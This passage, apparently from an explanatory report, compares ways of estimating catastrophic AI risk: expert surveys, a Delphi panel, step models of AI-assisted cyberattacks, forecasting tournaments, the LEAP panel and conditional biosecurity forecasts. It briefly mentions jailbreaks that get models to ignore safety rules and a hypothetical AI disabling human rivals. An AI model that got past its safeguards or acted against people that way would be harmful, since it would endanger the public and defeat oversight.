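The 24 probabilities cannot be added together because the risks overlap. A biological weapon designed with AI, for example, would count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. If a single event would set off all 18, the chance would be 10%. The panel did not estimate this overall chance, and MIT Sloan's press release, *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), warns against combining the figures.

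Evidence on what measures achieve is scarce, and the comparison between the two scenarios provides only a limited amount. For dangerous capabilities, the fall from 21.5% to 12% implies that mitigations would remove about 44% of the risk. But the researchers described the measures in a single sentence, so panellists may have imagined quite different ones, and calling the measures "cost-effective" presupposes that they are worth taking. The comparison also gives a government choosing between, say, mandatory audits and a licensing scheme no estimate of r or C for either.

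Selection bias matters here as it did in the surveys. The researchers could track invitations for two of their four recruitment channels, and 20% of those invited through these took part. Other panellists nominated themselves. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that self-nominated panellists may be more worried than other experts, and that having panellists rate only their own specialty may add to this. They also note that their panellists have no record as forecasters, and that in earlier research subject experts gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) did. Europeans and North Americans made up 79% of the panel.

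Panellists could also become co-authors. The paper has 188 authors, including a core team of five and many of the panellists. Co-authorship rewards weeks of unpaid work at little expense, and it probably did little to distort the numbers, since the answers were anonymous and only the core team analysed them. But a large part of the field has now signed the paper and is less likely to criticise it. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which paid for the study and reviewed its design, employs two of the authors.

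In a footnote, Saeri and colleagues say that their figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies", and that 10% is only a convenient reference level. They are less careful in their discussion, where they compare the results with risk limits from fields such as dam safety and conclude that the risks are intolerable. The website summary, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, also has a headline stating that 18 risks "carry" a probability of at least 10%, as if the panel had measured it. The footnote describes the figures correctly. The study is good evidence that specialists consider catastrophic harm within five years a serious possibility, and it records their reasons, but it is only weak evidence that the probability is 20% rather than 2%.

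### Splitting a harm into steps

Panellists in the Delphi study had to estimate the probability of a catastrophe directly from a short description of the risk. A quantitative risk model breaks that estimate into smaller ones. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first large example, a study of reactor accidents, in 1975. The study's analysts split a disaster into smaller events, gave each a probability, and combined the probabilities (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, 2026).

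SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, has adapted the idea to the misuse of AI. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, estimate the yearly damage from one type of attack as

damage = N × A × S × D

where N is the number of attackers, A the number of attempts each makes in a year, S the probability that an attempt succeeds, and D the damage from each success. An attempt succeeds only if every step in it does, so

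S = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ

where s₂ is the probability that the second step succeeds if the first one has, and so on.

This example uses invented numbers. Two hundred groups each attempt ten attacks a year, each attack has five steps, and a successful attack does $500,000 of damage. The middle row of the table shows the result if each step has a 50% chance of success, and the other rows show the result if the true chance is ten percentage points lower or higher.

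| Each step | Whole attack | Yearly damage |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.0% | $10 million |
| 50% | 3.1% | $31 million |
| 60% | 7.8% | $78 million |

An error of ten percentage points at each of five steps changes the answer by a factor of 2.5 or 3. If the estimates of N, A and D could each also be wrong by a factor of two, the true damage could be anywhere from $1.3 million to $620 million.

Those extremes occur only if every error is in the same direction. Independent errors would partly cancel, and the result would typically be wrong by a factor of three or four. But errors about AI are unlikely to be independent, since someone who overestimates AI at one step will probably overestimate it at the next. Jackson and colleagues add that AI's abilities tend to improve together, so the steps themselves are linked. A model with ten factors has 45 pairs that might be correlated, and most current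 models treat every pair as uncorrelated.

SaferAI deals with part of this problem when it combines the estimates. Its simulation picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, calculates the damage, and repeats this many times. This keeps an optimist's estimates from being mixed with a pessimist's. But the simulation leaves out links between the factors. For example, a higher success rate would probably attract more criminals.

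Splitting a harm into steps can also make it look less likely than it is. Ten steps that each have a 90% chance of success give only a 35% chance overall, and a cautious expert may hesitate to put any step above 90%. The model also includes only the routes its builders thought of, while a real attacker may find another.

Step models are much more dependable for comparing defences than for estimating total risk. In the example above, a defence that halves the chance of one step halves the yearly damage, whatever the other numbers are. The fraction of the risk removed, r, can therefore be roughly right even when the total is wrong by a factor of ten. This holds only if attackers do not switch to another route. A government would also still need the total to decide whether the defence is worth its cost.

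### From benchmark scores to losses

Murray and colleagues applied the method to nine types of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each type, they first used historical data to estimate the damage in a world without useful AI, and had a specialist review the numbers. To test whether such reviews catch mistakes, the SaferAI team falsified three of the twelve probabilities in a model it gave to one reviewer. Murray and colleagues report in the methods paper that he objected to all three. This is encouraging, though the test involved only one reviewer.

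Next, to link what an AI system can do to what criminals could do with it, they used two benchmarks: Cybench, which has 40 exercises from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws. They ranked the tasks by difficulty and chose five from each benchmark. For every factor in the model, they asked experts what its value would be if a given task were the hardest one that AI could reliably do. Anyone can then use a new AI system's benchmark results to estimate the damage without questioning the experts again.

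Human experts did this for only one of the nine types of attack, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. SaferAI approached 43 specialists and nine accepted. It asked each of them for up to 50 estimates, each consisting of a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay within that range. The experts answered in two rounds, with an online discussion in between. Talking directly clears up misunderstandings faster than written comments do, but it gives confident speakers an influence they would not have in a pure Delphi study.

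The nine specialists agreed fairly well on the probabilities of the steps but much less on quantities such as the number of attackers. They disagreed more about quantities as the AI in the question became more capable. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the no-AI baseline, apparently having overlooked it. Another gave the same answer for all five levels of AI ability. On a panel this small, slips like these can noticeably change the result.

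Language models playing the part of experts supplied the estimates for the other eight types of attack. In the risk models, the expected damage with the best AI available in October 2025 was above the no-AI baseline in seven of the nine cases and below it in two. Murray and colleagues attribute the decreases partly to the simulated experts giving ranges that were too narrow. AI has improved since then, so the estimates for systems that can do every task in both benchmarks may now be more relevant. These are significantly higher and more uncertain.

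The largest increase at the 2025 level was for phishing by amateurs, which depends most on skill at deceiving people. Neither benchmark measures that skill, so the estimate assumes that an AI system that is good at hacking exercises is also good at writing persuasive messages. That may well be true, but then the benchmark score contributes little to the result.

Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions and recommend the models for comparisons, such as which step of an attack to defend first. They publish the numbers so that critics can say which ones they reject. Critics of a step model can object to the estimate for a particular step and look for data on it, while those who doubt the Delphi study can only say that 21% seems too high.

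### What remains hard

Lawmakers are already calling for AI risk modelling and assessment, although the methods are still immature. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods, but does not define the term. A California law requires developers to assess catastrophic risks, defined as those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, a far lower threshold than the Delphi study's. Jackson and colleagues based their conclusions on a workshop where 22 experts discussed what such modelling still lacks.

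The most basic problem is a shortage of experts, because estimating how AI changes one step of an attack requires understanding both the attack and AI. The work is also slow and expensive. SaferAI says one model can take up to a month of part-time work from each expert. A company that releases several AI systems a year could not repeat that for every type of harm, which is why SaferAI turned to benchmarks and simulated experts. Participants also discussed using superforecasters, but doubted whether generalists could answer such technical questions.

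No set of models covers every way in which AI could do harm, so the total risk they estimate is best read as a lower bound. It can show that a risk is at least a certain size, but not that an AI system is safe. Estimates of AI's effect also require a baseline without AI, which will become harder to find as criminals come to use AI routinely. Records of past attacks rarely show whether AI was involved.

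The models have also never been tested against real outcomes. Insurers can compare a flood model with later floods, but the AI catastrophes being modelled have not happened. Jackson and colleagues suggest building several models on different assumptions and comparing them, as climate scientists do. Two models that give different estimates of total damage may still rank the available defences in the same order, and a decision-maker could act on that ranking with more confidence.

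Such agreement would be reassuring only if separate groups built the models, and the field is still small. Malcolm Murray, who led SaferAI's modelling work, wrote the workshop paper with ten others, and he and three of them are also among the Delphi study's 188 authors. Measurements would be a better check than more opinions. Nobody can test a whole chain of events that ends in catastrophe, but a controlled trial can measure how much AI helps novices with one step, replacing one of the experts' guesses with data.

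## Forecasting tournaments and standing expert panels

In a forecasting tournament, participants give probabilities for defined events, and the organisers score them on accuracy and usually reward the best. This gives participants a reason to think hard and report what they really believe, whereas the experts in the surveys and Delphi studies lost nothing if they were wrong. Over time, the scores also show whose judgment deserves more weight.

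Most superforecasters earned that name by finishing in the top 2% in some year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by the US intelligence services' research agency (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). They tended to stay accurate in later years, but their questions were mostly about near-term politics and economics. There is little evidence on whether their skill carries over to technical subjects or to events many decades away.

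### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and other large dangers. They worked through 59 questions, some about the next few years and others about whether humanity would survive to 2100.

The tournament had four stages:

1. Participants made their forecasts alone and wrote down their reasons.
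2. They joined teams of their own kind, experts with experts and superforecasters with superforecasters, and could revise.
3. The organisers merged these into mixed teams, where the two groups tried to persuade each other.
4. Participants read the arguments of another mixed team and could revise a last time.

The organisers rewarded both accuracy and persuasion. They can score forecasts for dates up to 2030 against what happens, and they gave prizes for written reasoning that helped other people forecast better.

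Prizes for accuracy would not work for the questions about 2050 and 2100, because participants would have to wait decades for the results and no one could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction. The institute instead used reciprocal scoring, which Philip Tetlock, the psychologist best known for research on superforecasters, and his colleagues had proposed in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022). Participants gave their own probability and also guessed what the other experts and superforecasters would say. The closest guesses earned the highest scores.

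Suppose Ann thinks AI has a 20% chance of causing extinction and guesses that the median superforecaster will say 2%. Ben thinks the chance is 1% and guesses a median of 0.5%. If the median turns out to be 0.4%, Ben scores better because his guess about it was closer. Their own probabilities don't directly affect their scores.

The case for reciprocal scoring is that someone who understands the arguments should also know how thoughtful people will respond to them. There is some evidence that people who do well at it also make more accurate short-range forecasts, but nobody knows whether that extends to forecasts for 2100.

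In both groups, the people with higher reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of risk. The top-scoring fifth of AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 3%, compared with 12% for AI experts as a whole. This could be because people tend to assume that others think as they do, so anyone with an unusually high estimate will probably guess too high for everyone else and lose points. The pattern therefore doesn't show that better forecasters are less worried. The superforecasters' better scores are also weak evidence of superior judgment, because superforecasters beat the experts only at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts with one another.

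### Four months of argument

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death within five years of more than 10% of the people alive at the start of that period. It counted any fall in the population below 5,000 as extinction. The figures for all causes come from the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023). In the experts' column, the figures for AI come from the AI specialists.

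| Median forecast for 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts' estimate was nearly six times the superforecasters' for an AI catastrophe and about eight times for extinction from AI. Superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe at 4%, almost twice their estimate for an AI catastrophe, but they considered AI about ten times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. They put the chance of extinction from AI by 2030 at one in a million.

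In the teams' written summaries, sceptics doubted that current methods would lead to human-level AI and pointed out that earlier predictions of it had failed. They also thought it would be extremely hard to kill nearly everyone, and that an AI system trying to disable its human rivals would have little reason to hunt down uncontacted peoples in remote forests. Participants who were more worried pointed to the speed of recent progress and to engineered pathogens. They also expected people to hand AI control of important systems because it would be much more efficient.

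In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 on the assumption that human-level AI arrives by 2070. Superforecasters raised their estimate from 0.225% to 1%, and experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. If the two groups had disagreed only about timing, this assumption should have closed the gap, but it only narrowed it from ninefold to sixfold. Most of the disagreement therefore seems to be about how dangerous such AI would be, although only about 20 experts answered, and the follow-up question did not specify that AI had to be the cause.

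Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views after four months of discussion with rewards for good arguments. Both sides had heard the opposing case at length, so misunderstandings probably explain little of their disagreement.

Different arguments might still have changed the participants' minds. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes an account by Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most. He thought the participants spread their efforts too thinly over the 59 questions and should have concentrated on a few central disagreements. He also noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise among the people he dealt with, though he saw only a small part of the tournament.

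Selection bias probably widened the gap. About 42% of the experts had been to a meetup of effective altruists, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and many of its members consider AI a leading threat to humanity. Superforecasters have a blind spot of their own: both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve by 2025, superforecasters by more, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

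The two groups agreed more about how to allocate resources than about probabilities. Both gave AI the largest share when dividing an extra $10,000 between different dangers, and again when dividing the time of 100 new researchers. Superforecasters put nuclear weapons first only in the final survey, and only when dividing $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on any of these dangers. They may have thought that AI risk was small but neglected. A funder deciding where to spend additional money could have acted on this agreement without settling which group was right about extinction.

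### LEAP, a panel that keeps answering

The tournament's participants stopped updating their forecasts a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the tournament did not measure how ChatGPT affected their views. The institute's next large project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), avoids this problem by surveying the same people about once a month. The institute started LEAP in June 2025 and plans to continue it for at least three years.

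In the first three waves, 339 experts completed at least one survey. They included 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public answered the same questions. Each wave has five or six questions with written resolution criteria, on subjects such as AI's share of electricity use or its scores on a benchmark. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year, and the institute adds prizes for accuracy and for the best written reasons. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes.

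The 1.7 million words written in the first three waves show how people can draw opposite conclusions from the same events. One expert thought AI's progress since ChatGPT did not justify expecting rapid progress over the next five years, while another considered the same progress immense and expected highly autonomous systems.

For many questions, panellists give a range as well as a best guess, which lets Murphy and colleagues separate two kinds of uncertainty. They combine all the individual forecasts into one distribution and use the formula

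total variance = average variance within each person's forecast + variance between people's mean forecasts

Across LEAP's questions, disagreement between experts made up 51% of the total variance in their forecasts, and the experts' own uncertainty made up the other 49%. Even if a government knew which expert to believe, about half of the uncertainty would typically remain. To illustrate the calculation, suppose one expert expects AI to assist with 10% of working hours in 2030 and another expects 30%, each with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The variance within each forecast is 5² = 25. Each mean lies 10 points from their average, so the variance between them is 10² = 100. Disagreement therefore makes up 100/125, or 80%, of the total in this example.

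LEAP, like other studies, has a selection problem. Only about 280 of the roughly 4,000 experts on the institute's lists (7%) took part, and some others joined on a colleague's recommendation. People with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of the experts the institute had set out to reach but 28% of those who responded, while the share of employees of leading AI companies fell from 18% to 8%. The institute gives more weight to underrepresented groups and less to overrepresented ones, and found that this hardly changed its main results. That is somewhat reassuring, but weights can correct only for traits the institute measured. If worried economists are more likely to join than unworried economists of the same age and background, the weights will not remove that bias.

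### A share mistaken for a probability

The first LEAP report, published in November 2025, contained a mistake in one of its most quotable results. Panellists had read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%.

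Yarrow Bouchard pointed out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) that panellists had not given those probabilities. The institute had asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. Bouchard compared this to an election, where a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote does not mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

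Let q be the probability that an expert gives to rapid progress. If it happens, the expert expects a share a of the panel to recognise it, and if it does not, a share b to choose "rapid" anyway. The share the expert should predict is

q × a + (1 − q) × b

Here are three imaginary experts with different beliefs:

| Expert | Chance of rapid progress (q) | Share saying "rapid" if it happens (a) | Share saying "rapid" if it doesn't (b) | Predicted share |
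|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 23% | 100% | 0% | 23% |
| Ben | 20% | 95% | 5% | 23% |
| Carla | 5% | 80% | 20% | 23% |

All three answer 23%, though Ann considers rapid progress more than four times as likely as Carla does. Only Ann's answer equals the probability she gives rapid progress, because she expects the panel to be unanimous and right. Experts like Carla, who think rapid progress unlikely and expect the panel to split, predict a share higher than their own probability. Someone who was nearly certain of rapid progress and expected a similar split would predict a share lower than theirs.

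Even this calculation assumes that panellists answered the question as written. The blogger titotal doubts that many did. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly scenario descriptions, and did not end with a reminder of what to estimate. One superforecaster admitted misreading it. Some of the answers are therefore probably shares and others probabilities, with no way to tell them apart.

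The institute accepted the main point, rewrote the passages and corrected its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. The corrected report states that the average expert expects 23% of LEAP panellists to say that progress best matches the rapid scenario. The institute defended the question itself, arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, whereas a panel vote gives a definite result for scoring forecasts. It added that each of the report's five main findings rests on several pieces of evidence. Both replies are fair, and titotal agreed that the error did not invalidate the rest of the report.

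The institute could have prevented most of the problem by asking instead for the probability that a majority of the panel would choose "rapid". Ben and Carla both expect the majority to be right whatever happens, so Ben would have answered 20% and Carla 5%, which is what they believe. The institute could still have scored the answers. titotal recommended asking this kind of question alongside a direct one about the panellist's own view.

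Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario involved a lot of progress, including household robots that can load a dishwasher, and that panellists had no lower option. Starting from such a description may lead people to expect more progress. One of the report's authors replied that panellists who expected less could still choose "slow" as the best match, and that some of them thought AI had already reached that level. Giving part of the panel a scenario in which AI makes no progress would show how much the starting description affects their answers.

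In February 2026, Good Judgment, the company from which LEAP recruits its superforecasters, made another complaint about how the institute summarises LEAP. *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) says that a blog post about the fifth wave left out qualifications that appear in the full report. Anyone quoting a LEAP figure should look up the exact question first.

### How the panel's views have moved

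In its eighth wave, in April and May 2026, the institute repeated a question from the first wave about how important AI will be by 2040. The question uses a scale that ranks technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8 (the century), agriculture at level 9 (the millennium) and the rise of humans at level 10. Panellists divide 100% probability among the levels. Someone who puts 50% on level 7 and 50% on level 9 has an expected level of 8.

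The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of people who took part both times, including 264 experts and superforecasters:

| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Unlike the changes between AI Impacts' rounds, these can't come from surveying different people, though people who stay on a panel for nine months may differ from those who leave. The average also obscures movement in both directions, as 15% of participants went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one. The share of experts who considered "technology of the century" the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%.

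The superforecasters changed their forecasts most. In 2022 they were more sceptical than the experts, but on at least one question they now expect faster progress. Their median date for AI that can complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2037 for the public.

The eighth wave also asked about artificial general intelligence. The institute defined it as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that more than half of LEAP's panellists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median date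 of 2047.

It is easy to misread the 2050 date, because it applies only if the event happens at all. The overall chance by 2050 is about

0.8 × 0.5 = 40%

and by 2039 it is about 20%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which would be around 2057 if it rises steadily between 2050 and 2065. (These are approximations, since the median answers to two questions need not come from the same expert.) In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, the even-odds date for machines that can do every task, including physical ones, was 2042. LEAP's experts gave a later date for an easier target. They include economists and policy specialists as well as AI researchers, and the two groups of researchers word their questions and combine the answers differently, so it's hard to say which difference matters most.

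### What the panel expects to go wrong

The ninth wave, in May and June 2026, concerned risk. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert saw a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%. Panellists most often had in mind errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and cyberattacks. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and the deliberate use of AI as a weapon.

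Experts gave a 50% chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2035 and a 25% chance that it will come by 2031. Multiplying these by the 62% chance that it happens at all gives an overall chance of about 31% by 2035 and 16% by 2031.

Experts and superforecasters also gave a 50% chance that by 2030 the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. This did not count under the resolution criteria because Anthropic had already released both models. Someone asking whether governments will intervene at all would probably count it and put the probability above 50%.

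The panel expected two of the world's ten largest economies to be authoritarian in 2040, the same number as now. The tenth wave, in June and July 2026, covered AI's benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert predicted American chatbot users would on average want about $450 to give up AI for a month in 2026.

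### Why the headline numbers differ

The surveys, the Delphi study, the tournament and LEAP have produced risk figures from below 1% to 70%. The answers in this table are medians unless marked otherwise.

| Respondents | Event | By when | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (AI Impacts, 2023) | AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Within 100 years | 5% |
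| AI researchers (AI Impacts, 2024) | Same event | No date | 10% |
| Attendees of the Summit on Existential Security (2026) | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | 25% |
| AI risk specialists (Delphi study, 2025) | Dangerous AI capabilities cause over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or intangible harm on a civilisational scale | Within five years | 21.5% (mean) |
| AI experts (tournament, 2022) | AI kills over a tenth of humanity | 2100 | 12% |
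| Superforecasters (tournament, 2022) | Same event | 2100 | 2.1% |
| AI experts (tournament, 2022) | AI causes extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters (tournament, 2022) | Same event | 2100 | 0.38% |
| Experts (LEAP, 2026) | AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% |
| Superforecasters (LEAP, 2026) | Same event | 2050 | 70% |
| US public (LEAP, 2026) | Same event | 2050 | 35% |
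| Experts (LEAP, 2026) | AI kills over a tenth of humanity | 2050 | 1% if AI progress is slow, 5% if rapid |

The LEAP panel's estimate of the risk of AI disaster depends heavily on how "disaster" is defined. In the same wave and for the same year, the panel gave a 62% probability to the smaller event and between 1% and 5% to the death of a tenth of humanity. A newspaper could report either figure as the experts' estimate of the risk, although the first is at least 12 times the second.

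Forecasts in the tournament depended heavily on who made them. For the same event and date, experts' estimates were six to eight times the superforecasters'. Yet when LEAP asked about a smaller event, superforecasters gave a slightly higher estimate than experts. Superforecasters expect serious accidents but doubt that one will kill a large part of humanity, so they are not simply more optimistic about AI.

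The LEAP experts' 62% is about 160 times the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction. Roughly, a factor of 21 comes from changing the event, since experts' forecasts fall from 62% for the smaller disaster to 3% for extinction. The remaining factor of 8 comes from asking superforecasters instead of experts. The comparison is imperfect because the experts surveyed in 2022 and 2026 were not the same. The extinction forecasts also ran to 2100 instead of 2050, which can only have raised them, so the change of event would have mattered even more with the same deadline.

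The Delphi panel's forecast of a "catastrophic" outcome is close to one of LEAP's, although it seems far more alarming than anything LEAP's experts said about mass death. The Delphi panel put the chance of such an outcome within five years at 21.5%. LEAP's experts implied a chance of about 16% that LEAP's smaller event, which has the same financial threshold, will happen by 2031. The two groups may have had much the same future in mind, in which AI causes very expensive damage but most people survive.

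## Conditional forecasts of what capabilities and policies would change

Most of the forecasts so far concern how likely a disaster is. A government choosing a measure also needs to know how much the measure would reduce that risk, so it needs the probability of disaster if it adopts the measure and the probability if it does not. If a forecaster gives 6% with the measure and 10% without it, the measure seems to remove 40% of the risk, which is the r in the cost-benefit calculation. The 6% alone would not show whether the measure helps, because the risk without it could be higher or lower.

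### When the difference misleads

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the next generation of AI is dangerous and an 80% chance that it is fairly safe. A licensing law would halve the chance of a disaster either way, from 20% to 10% if AI is dangerous and from 2% to 1% if it is fairly safe. The government will see some warning signs, so it is much more likely to pass the law if AI is dangerous (80%) than if it is fairly safe (10%). Out of 100 equally likely futures, the numbers are:

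| | With licensing | Without licensing |
|---|---|---|
| AI is dangerous | 16 futures, 10% risk in each | 4 futures, 20% risk in each |
| AI is fairly safe | 8 futures, 1% risk in each | 72 futures, 2% risk in each |
| Average risk | 7.0% | 2.9% |

A forecaster who understood all this would put the chance of a disaster at 7% if the government passes the law and 2.9% if it doesn't. But the law halves the risk, from an average of 5.6% if the government never passed it to 2.8% if it passed it in all 100 futures. Anyone who took the difference between the two forecasts for the law's effect would wrongly conclude that licensing more than doubles the risk.

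Both conditional forecasts are correct. They give the risk to expect after learning that the government has passed the law, and that news is itself a sign of danger. A causal estimate gives the risk if the government passed the law and everything else stayed the same. In an election example from Astral Codex Ten, voters may turn to the Democrats because the economy is already bad, and it may stay bad afterwards. Forecasters could then rightly expect a worse economy after a Democratic win without thinking that Democrats harm the economy.

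One remedy is to ask about each set of circumstances separately. The forecaster above would then put the risk at 10% with licensing and 20% without it if AI is dangerous, and at 1% and 2% if AI is fairly safe, so the benefit of licensing would be obvious. But the number of questions grows quickly with each added circumstance. Ten yes-or-no circumstances have 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a human panel, though some companies hope that AI forecasters can manage them.

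Researchers can also ask people to estimate the effect of a policy, other things being equal. Nobody can score these estimates, because nobody can observe the same world both with and without the policy. Even an ordinary conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition comes true.

The distinction between what a condition causes and what it is a sign of matters less when the condition is a test result. A company whose model has just passed a biology exam wants to know what else the result is a sign of, and a conditional forecast is the right tool for that, even though passing the exam doesn't cause epidemics.

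### AI and the risk of an epidemic

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarizes the largest study of this kind on biological weapons, which appeared in July 2025. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%.

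Participants then re-estimated this probability under each of 13 assumptions about what AI could do. One was that, in early 2026, AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures the ability to work out why an experiment has gone wrong. The median expert's estimate rose to 1.5% under that assumption. Some other capabilities raised it by about as much. The superforecasters' answers were similar to the experts', unlike in the 2022 tournament.

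Most participants expected AI to reach this level on the virology test only after 2030. But when the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested OpenAI's o3 model, they found that it had done so by April 2025, which means the condition was met before the study was published.

If the experts meant what they said, their estimates should then have risen to about 1.5%. Some evidence suggests that forecasters' estimates did not rise. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a later survey of 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists, which the institute began after August 2025. Respondents forecast a slightly broader event, an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, and their median estimate was again 0.3%. The two panels had different mixes of people, and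 some members of the second may not have heard about the virology result. But people who see AI pass a hard test may also decide that the test was a poorer guide to danger than they had thought, a reaction that forecasters can easily overlook when they imagine the result in advance.

Parry and colleagues also asked about a more direct test of the danger, a laboratory trial in which novices attempt tasks needed to make a virus, some with AI and some with only the internet. If a future trial found that 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, the median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise to 0.7%. If half succeeded, it would rise to 1.3%, close to the 1.25% that experts in the first study gave assuming AI had enabled half of non-experts to synthesise live influenza virus. When 65 of the forecasters learned that a real trial had found no significant benefit from AI, their median fell only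 from 0.3% to 0.2%.

The first study is most useful to a government for its questions about safeguards. Starting from the 1.25%, the median expert's estimate fell to 0.4% on the assumption that two sets of measures were in place:

- AI companies keep their leading models proprietary and protect them against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules.
- The law requires companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders.

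This gives an estimate of r, which the Delphi study and the surveys could supply only for vague bundles of measures or not at all:

r = (1.25 − 0.4) / 1.25 = 68%

At $5 million a life, an epidemic with 100,000 deaths costs $500 billion. The safeguards would then be worth 1.25% × 68% × $500 billion, or about $4.25 billion a year, and more if the epidemic killed more than 100,000 people. This estimate applies only if AI has already given novices this ability. The 0.4% also covers both measures together, so a government with little money can't use it to choose between them.

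The institute specified AI's capabilities before asking about safeguards, so forecasters no longer had reason to treat the safeguards as a sign that AI was dangerous. This removes the main problem in the licensing example, though some forecasters may still have assumed that governments would pass a screening law only after a near-disaster. The forecast effect of the safeguards is probably closer to a causal estimate than most conditional forecasts are, but it is based on opinion rather than a trial.

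### Slow and rapid progress

The institute's standing panel, LEAP, uses the pace of AI progress as its condition. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant in 2030, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. These are the median expert's answers from the ninth wave, in May and June 2026, as the Forecasting Research Institute reports them:

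| Forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| AI's share of all catastrophic risk this century | about 30% | 67% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

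A catastrophe here, as in the 2022 tournament, means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a catastrophe could happen.

Overall, the panel expected that two of the ten largest economies would be authoritarian through 2040, the same number as now (China and Russia). If AI progressed rapidly, however, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the other eight would become authoritarian by then, and a 5% chance that at least three would. Those who expected more backsliding argued that AI strengthens surveillance, censorship and repression.

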